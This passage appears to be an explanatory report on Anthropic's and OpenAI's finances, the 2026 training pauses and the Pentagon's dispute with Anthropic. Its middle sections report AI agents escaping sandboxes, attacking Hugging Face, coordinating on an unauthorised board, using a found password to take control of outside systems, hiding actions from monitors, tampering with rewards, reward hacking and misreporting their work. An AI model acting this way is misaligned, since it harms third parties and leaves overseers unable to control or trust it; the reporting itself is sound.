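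That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must balance it against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, but the law gives them wide discretion in how they do so. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors ignore this duty, but the people the company affects cannot. A public benefit corporation is therefore allowed to put safety before profit but faces little legal pressure to do so.

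### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that only $2.4 billion of this spending went on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

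These figures suggest that Anthropic's existing products bring in more money than they cost to run, and that the strain on its budget comes from developing new models. That matters for safety, because the company could in principle train less and still serve its customers at a profit. But Anthropic allocates compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides between training and serving. Its customers also wanted more compute than it had, so meeting all the demand would have raised its serving costs.

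Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year, the amount by which running costs exceeded revenue, was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. Most of the gap comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion and have the right to exchange the loan for 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value triples, that right is worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss although it has paid out nothing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss to such changes in value.

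Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half was positive.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from an amended prospectus that third-quarter revenue rose to $16.96 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion in earlier press reports. Anthropic nevertheless went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion spent on compute at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash expense for a programme that matches employees' donations. The high price of short-notice compute shows why Anthropic signs long contracts even though they bind it for years.

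### How much computing capacity Anthropic has agreed to buy

Newspapers published very different totals for these contracts in September and October 2026, mainly because Anthropic had left the total blank. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the company's table of contractual obligations was empty in the first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the October prospectus. Reporters had to add up individual contracts or rely on leaked drafts, and they differed on what to include.

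Fortune's figure of $417 billion, relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, covers agreements with compute suppliers that begin in 2026 or 2027. It excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Reuters' $518 billion came from an earlier, confidential draft and was the minimum Anthropic expected to spend over a decade, and that MarketWatch's $807 billion combines firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

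| Total | Published | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | October | Supplier agreements starting in 2026 or 2027 |
| $518 billion | 29 September | Minimum expected spending over ten years |
| $807 billion | 26 October | Firm commitments and possible further spending |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, from Anthropic |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

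The last figure is the best measure of Anthropic's obligations. The payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

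Reuters found that about 80% of the spending in the earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. If the same proportion applied to the later total, Anthropic could avoid around $180 billion but would still have to pay about $720 billion, more than ten times its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending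 over several years.

### The two companies' share offerings

Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the IPO, the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO on record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, with the first trade at $111.50.

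Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the IPO proceeds. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six design or make chips or run data centres, so almost a quarter of the new capital came from companies that will earn money from Anthropic's growth.

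Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell their shares, and the co-founders and other large holders up to 365, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The staff therefore have a direct interest in the share price during the company's first year on the stock market.

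OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a public offering, but Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that the company has moved it to 2027. OpenAI remains privately held, and outsiders know less about its finances than about Anthropic's.

### What a fall in sales would do

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI commit it to fixed payments, while its revenue varies. The first contract, for the Colossus data centres, costs up to $15 billion a year and runs until May 2029. Anthropic had signed several more by October, and UA.News puts their combined value at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Spread evenly from October 2026 to December 2029, that maximum would come to about $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SpaceXAI is only one of Anthropic's several suppliers.

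If Anthropic's quarterly revenue fell by 25%, from $17.0 billion to $12.7 billion, perhaps because a competitor released a better model, the same rent would take up 73% of revenue. Anthropic would still have to pay for chips it no longer needed to serve customers. Its operating loss would rise from under $0.6 billion to as much as $4.8 billion a quarter, or about $4 billion if partner fees and marketing costs fell in line with sales.

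An exit clause may reduce the amount Anthropic is obliged to pay. Verdict reported, citing SpaceX's filing, that either company could end the original SpaceXAI agreement with 90 days' notice. If the later contracts kept that clause, Anthropic's unavoidable payments would be closer to $9 billion than $120 billion. But SpaceXAI could also use the clause, which would leave Anthropic three months to find other chips.

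Anthropic has large reserves for such a case. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. The proceeds of the IPO and the private sale raise that to roughly $237 billion, minus whatever it has spent since. This is more than three times what it owes suppliers in the year to September 2027, so a bad year would not make it insolvent.

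A slump that lasted until the end of the decade would be much more serious. If quarterly revenue fell to $12.7 billion and stayed there, Anthropic would take in about $216 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. With its reserves, it would have $453 billion, barely more than the $451.6 billion it expects to owe for purchases and leases over that period. That would leave almost nothing for salaries, partners' fees or tax. This calculation ignores new borrowing and any contracts that Anthropic could cancel or resell. Without those, revenue would have to recover for the company to meet its existing commitments and pay its other costs.

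Revenue could also soon outgrow the contracts if it keeps growing at anything close to the third quarter's rate of 47%. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributes partly to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. If it had bought less in advance, it would have had to turn customers away or pay higher prices for compute at short notice.

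### Circular financing

Some of the money that developers spend on compute comes from the companies that sell it. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Under the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025).

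Microsoft pays Anthropic $5 billion for shares. Anthropic spends the $5 billion on Azure, and Microsoft records it as revenue. To supply the capacity, Microsoft buys chips, many of them from Nvidia. The higher sales help the share prices of both Microsoft and Nvidia. The additional compute helps Anthropic grow and sell its next shares at a higher price, and Microsoft can then record a gain on the shares it already owns.

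In effect, Microsoft has paid for its stake with computing time. The investment costs it less than $5 billion because it charges more for computing than it spends on running the data centres. In a similar but larger exchange, OpenAI agreed as part of its recapitalisation to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, one of its two largest shareholders.

Critics worry that such deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is, since some of a cloud company's revenue exists only because the company supplied the cash. But Microsoft's $5 billion would cover at most a sixth of Anthropic's Azure contract, and adding all of Nvidia's investment would bring that to half. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic also gets computing power for its money, which it uses to earn revenue from thousands of businesses. Manufacturers of aircraft and telephone equipment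 have long lent their customers money in much the same way.

The greater danger is that supplier and customer have financial trouble at the same time. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, a cloud company that had invested in it would lose revenue while its shares in Anthropic lost value. Anthropic is also connected to Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal from October 2026 in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

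Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion. Used TPUs may be hard to resell, because fewer companies have software for them than for Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, said that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

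A separate agreement lets Anthropic pay Broadcom some of its rent in convertible notes, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, annual interest would rise from $900 million to $1.3 billion, or Broadcom could take shares worth almost $11.8 billion. Anthropic would therefore face more expensive financing when weak sales left it most in need of money.

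### The Federal Trade Commission's staff report

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law in the United States, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about earlier deals of this kind. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

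The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers and rights to part of their revenue. In some cases the cloud companies also had rights to be consulted about decisions, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. In return, the developers received discounted compute and access to scarce chips. Some cloud companies could see confidential information about the developers' models, finances or customers, and could use the models in their own products.

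The staff identified three ways these terms could harm competition. Other AI companies might find it harder to obtain chips and skilled engineers. Developers might find it too expensive or technically difficult to switch suppliers. And the cloud companies could learn things about AI development that their competitors could not. The report did not conclude that any of the five companies had broken the law, and it did not measure how often these harms had occurred.

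Anthropic has eased the second concern by buying from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and by building software that now distributes its work across four kinds of chip. It also plans to lease equipment directly and place it in data centres that other companies run, to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. But UA.News lists $42 billion of possible financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, and Google and AMD tie part of their money to equipment that Anthropic leases or puts into operation. Anthropic can choose where to run a model, but it may still have to take a supplier's chips to get that supplier's money.

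### Whether investors now decide

OpenAI's history best supports the claim. The company needed capital before each major change in its structure, and this need led it to admit investors in 2019 and remove the limit on their returns in 2025. Between those two changes, all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. The foundation can still appoint the whole board, but later directors know what happened to those who voted against him.

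Investors did not get everything they wanted, however. OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the non-profit's control after two state attorneys general intervened. The attorneys general also secured the rule that directors must leave profit out of decisions about safety. The employees' threat to leave in 2023 may have mattered as much as Microsoft's money, because a cloud company can replace a developer's chips more easily than its researchers.

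At Anthropic, the largest investors have even fewer formal powers. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price, but strategic partners mostly own Class N shares, which have no general votes. They have more leverage as suppliers. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, according to Kahn. All four develop AI models of their own, and any of them could refuse to supply Anthropic with additional chips during a shortage.

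Fixed financial obligations influence a company's decisions without anyone giving an order. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI companies training on its models' answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share comes to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose that revenue if it fully enforced its terms, and a company with smaller commitments could accept the loss more easily.

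In the short term, though, Anthropic can afford to put safety first. If holding back a model cost it $5.4 billion, equal to its entire revenue growth between the second and third quarters, it would lose about 2% of its reserves after the IPO. Its prospectus discloses one delay to training, and on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" and not to bend to business or political pressure. If Anthropic rushes a release in 2027, fear of competitors will be a more plausible explanation than a shortage of cash. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus this way, and thinks Anthropic will slow its own development only if the rest of the industry does the same. By 2029 a shortage of cash could be a much stronger explanation, because the reserves will be smaller and the annual payments higher.

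Only Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees, who own shares, can overrule them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company, but the pledge is not binding.

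## The training pauses of 2026 and the pressure to race

Even a company with plenty of cash may rush because it fears that a competitor will overtake it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training to work on safety. Their pauses are evidence of how cautious companies can be while competing.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

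The capability spread μ determines how much recklessness helps. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, it doesn't care who succeeds, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

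Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams are then in the same position, so there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. In an equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if its capability is less than ε below that of its best rival, which has a probability of ε/μ. If another team wins, the first team can expect a value of s(1 − e). If it wins itself, it can expect s, which is se more. The lower safety level is therefore worth ε × se/μ. Its cost is the additional risk ε, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

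se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if μ is at least ne. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne), which matches the paper's result.

With μ = e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and five choose s = 1/5, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. In the two-team race, a team at s = 1/2 that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.5 from its better chance of winning and loses 0.01 × 0.5 from the added risk, so it has no reason to change its safety level. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and a team's precautions matter to it only if it wins.

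Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when every team knows all the capabilities. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| No capabilities | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 67% | 83% |
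| All capabilities | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity helps in every case. Knowledge makes things worse, which is awkward for an industry that publishes its test scores.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. A company that finishes a month late can still sell its AI system, so developers are not competing for a single prize and have less to lose than the model assumes. Precautions can also make a system more appealing, because customers don't want one that ignores their instructions. On the other hand, the model includes only the disaster that the winner might cause at the end, whereas in 2026 unreleased systems did damage while companies were still testing them. Teams in the model also choose their safety level once, without agreements or regulators, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move them away from the equilibrium. The percentages are therefore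 not forecasts, but the model does offer a reason why a company that would prefer more safety might still not choose it alone.

### Anthropic's pledge and its spring slowdown

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's argument concerned what would happen if one developer paused while others continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

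This is close to the reasoning in the race model, where a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. It also means the policy now offers the least protection when the race is closest.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed some of its work that spring, and explained why in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The problem was in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs of reward hacking.

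By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Anthropic has not given a cost for any of these measures.

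An experiment suggests why the backlog mattered. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. The experiment concentrated flaws that a normal training run would mix with sound tasks, and Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour. But it is direct evidence of how haste could make a model more dangerous, since environments that nobody has time to check are more likely to reward cheating.

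### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the sandbox, or isolated computing environment, in which they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They got out through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

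OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had reviewed each kind of work. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

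OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the breach had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, so even $15 million is only about eight hours of that spending. The new monitoring may cost far more in the long run because, unlike a pause, it is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

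On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model that had no part in the breach, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, confirmed the rating on 1 September and, according to AFP, began the rollout on 3 September.

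Test results are mixed on whether the extra weeks made Astra safer. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol in simulations to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on.

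### Anthropic's August pause

The breach led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own, and on 30 July it reported three. Its models had entered real computer systems during tests because a partner's faulty configuration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems were real. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside system and accessed a person's data. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

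Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic told Axios that it used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and install monitoring that can block an escape attempt as it happens (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic has not published the cost of this pause either.

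Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, according to Nolan (2026). The pause showed the limits of its spring overhaul, which had given too little attention to tests run by other organisations. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

### OpenAI's September pause and the model it shelved

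On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint, the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity after a highest-priority alert unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this was a highest-priority alert, the run continued about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

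OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It restarted RL training and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, whose maintainers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported it.

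Outside reviewers found other problems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disclosed on 22 October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

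During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had contacted the chatbot, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Training a model to persist can also make it less willing to stop at a limit.

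It is not known how many sales OpenAI lost by cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. A model that misreports its own work might also have driven business customers away, so the cautious choice may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest.

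### Anthropic's delayed base model

Anthropic disclosed its longest known delay only in its October share prospectus. It had put off pre-training a new frontier base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that a frontier training run can cost many millions of dollars, but does not give the cost of the delay. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could hold back its models and its revenue growth.

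Unlike the August pauses, this delay was meant to prevent a theft rather than respond to an incident. Securing the weights reduces the risk of misuse by criminals and hostile states. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors, so even a company that cared only about profit might have waited.

### The proposals for a general slowdown

In August, people in the industry, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic itself called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to set a common pace. It distinguished this from slowing down on its own, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

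In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors and the Hugging Face breach had shown what misaligned agents might do. He warned that more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He did not ask companies to stop training, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

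The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so they could check training and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, without letting China overtake them in the meantime. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support.

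Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents like those of 2026, which happened before release.

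According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". This treats countries as so hostile to one another that coming second looks like defeat. China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both objections make the international step harder, though they appeal to opposite interests.

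Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A common speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the rules, though it doesn't make the danger unreal.

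Anthropic's business plan creates a further difficulty because it relies on the process that Amodei gives as a reason to slow down, using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus that this is the company's core plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and again argued that the risks depend on how developers build AI. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't. He also worries that Anthropic induces others to race to build superintelligence by doing so itself.

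### How much the pauses prove

These events do not fit the strict version of the race argument, which holds that any company that slows down alone must lose. OpenAI held back its largest RL run and abandoned a product launch. Anthropic moved engineers off new features and delayed a base model while preparing for its stock market listing. Neither company was under a legal order to do so, and Anthropic did much of this before its July incidents came to light.

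But the pauses put little existing revenue at risk. OpenAI continued to work on customer products in August, and Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter that included its RL pause. The companies mostly gave up development time, whose value outsiders cannot measure. Lost time will also cost Anthropic more as its fixed payments for compute grow.

The August pauses are a weak test of whether a company will slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their RL training within weeks of each other, so neither held back for long while its main rival continued at full speed. After such serious incidents, each also had self-interested reasons to pause, such as reassuring customers and avoiding another breach. The decisions about GPT-6.1 Astra and the delayed base model are better evidence because neither was a direct response to damage the model had done, although in both cases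 caution also protected something commercially valuable.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two-week RL pause and its 11-day pause in September total 25 days, about a fifteenth of a year, the shorter period that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. A year's delay would give competitors much more time to catch up, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it did not want to take that competitive risk alone. The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies under commercial pressure can stop for weeks, especially after a scare, but nobody has yet seen one stop for long while its rivals continued.

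Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when its repairs were good enough for it to resume. Embedded evaluators could make those decisions easier to check, but under Amodei's first step they would only verify, assess and report, and the company would still decide when to restart.

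## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause training, but when Anthropic limited military use of Claude, it faced a customer that could punish it for doing so. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, and Anthropic refused two uses.

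The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Google ended more quietly. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used computer vision to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google became one of its suppliers. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work. Their protest led Google to decide in June 2018 not to renew the contract, and to pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, notably the data-analysis company Palantir. Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI.

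### From contract to ultimatum

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years. Most of the public evidence about what followed comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts that neither side disputed.

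US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

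In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare and surveillance for different reasons. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. That objection could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold more location records, purchase records and social media posts than its staff could ever read. An AI system could combine them into a profile of every citizen, and this problem would get worse as models improve.

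The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts already set limits on the military, and that a supplier should not add its own. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security, designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

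Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

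### What the other developers accepted

xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, as Axios reported at the time. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound much like the ones Anthropic had asked for, which raises the question of why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI but punished Anthropic.

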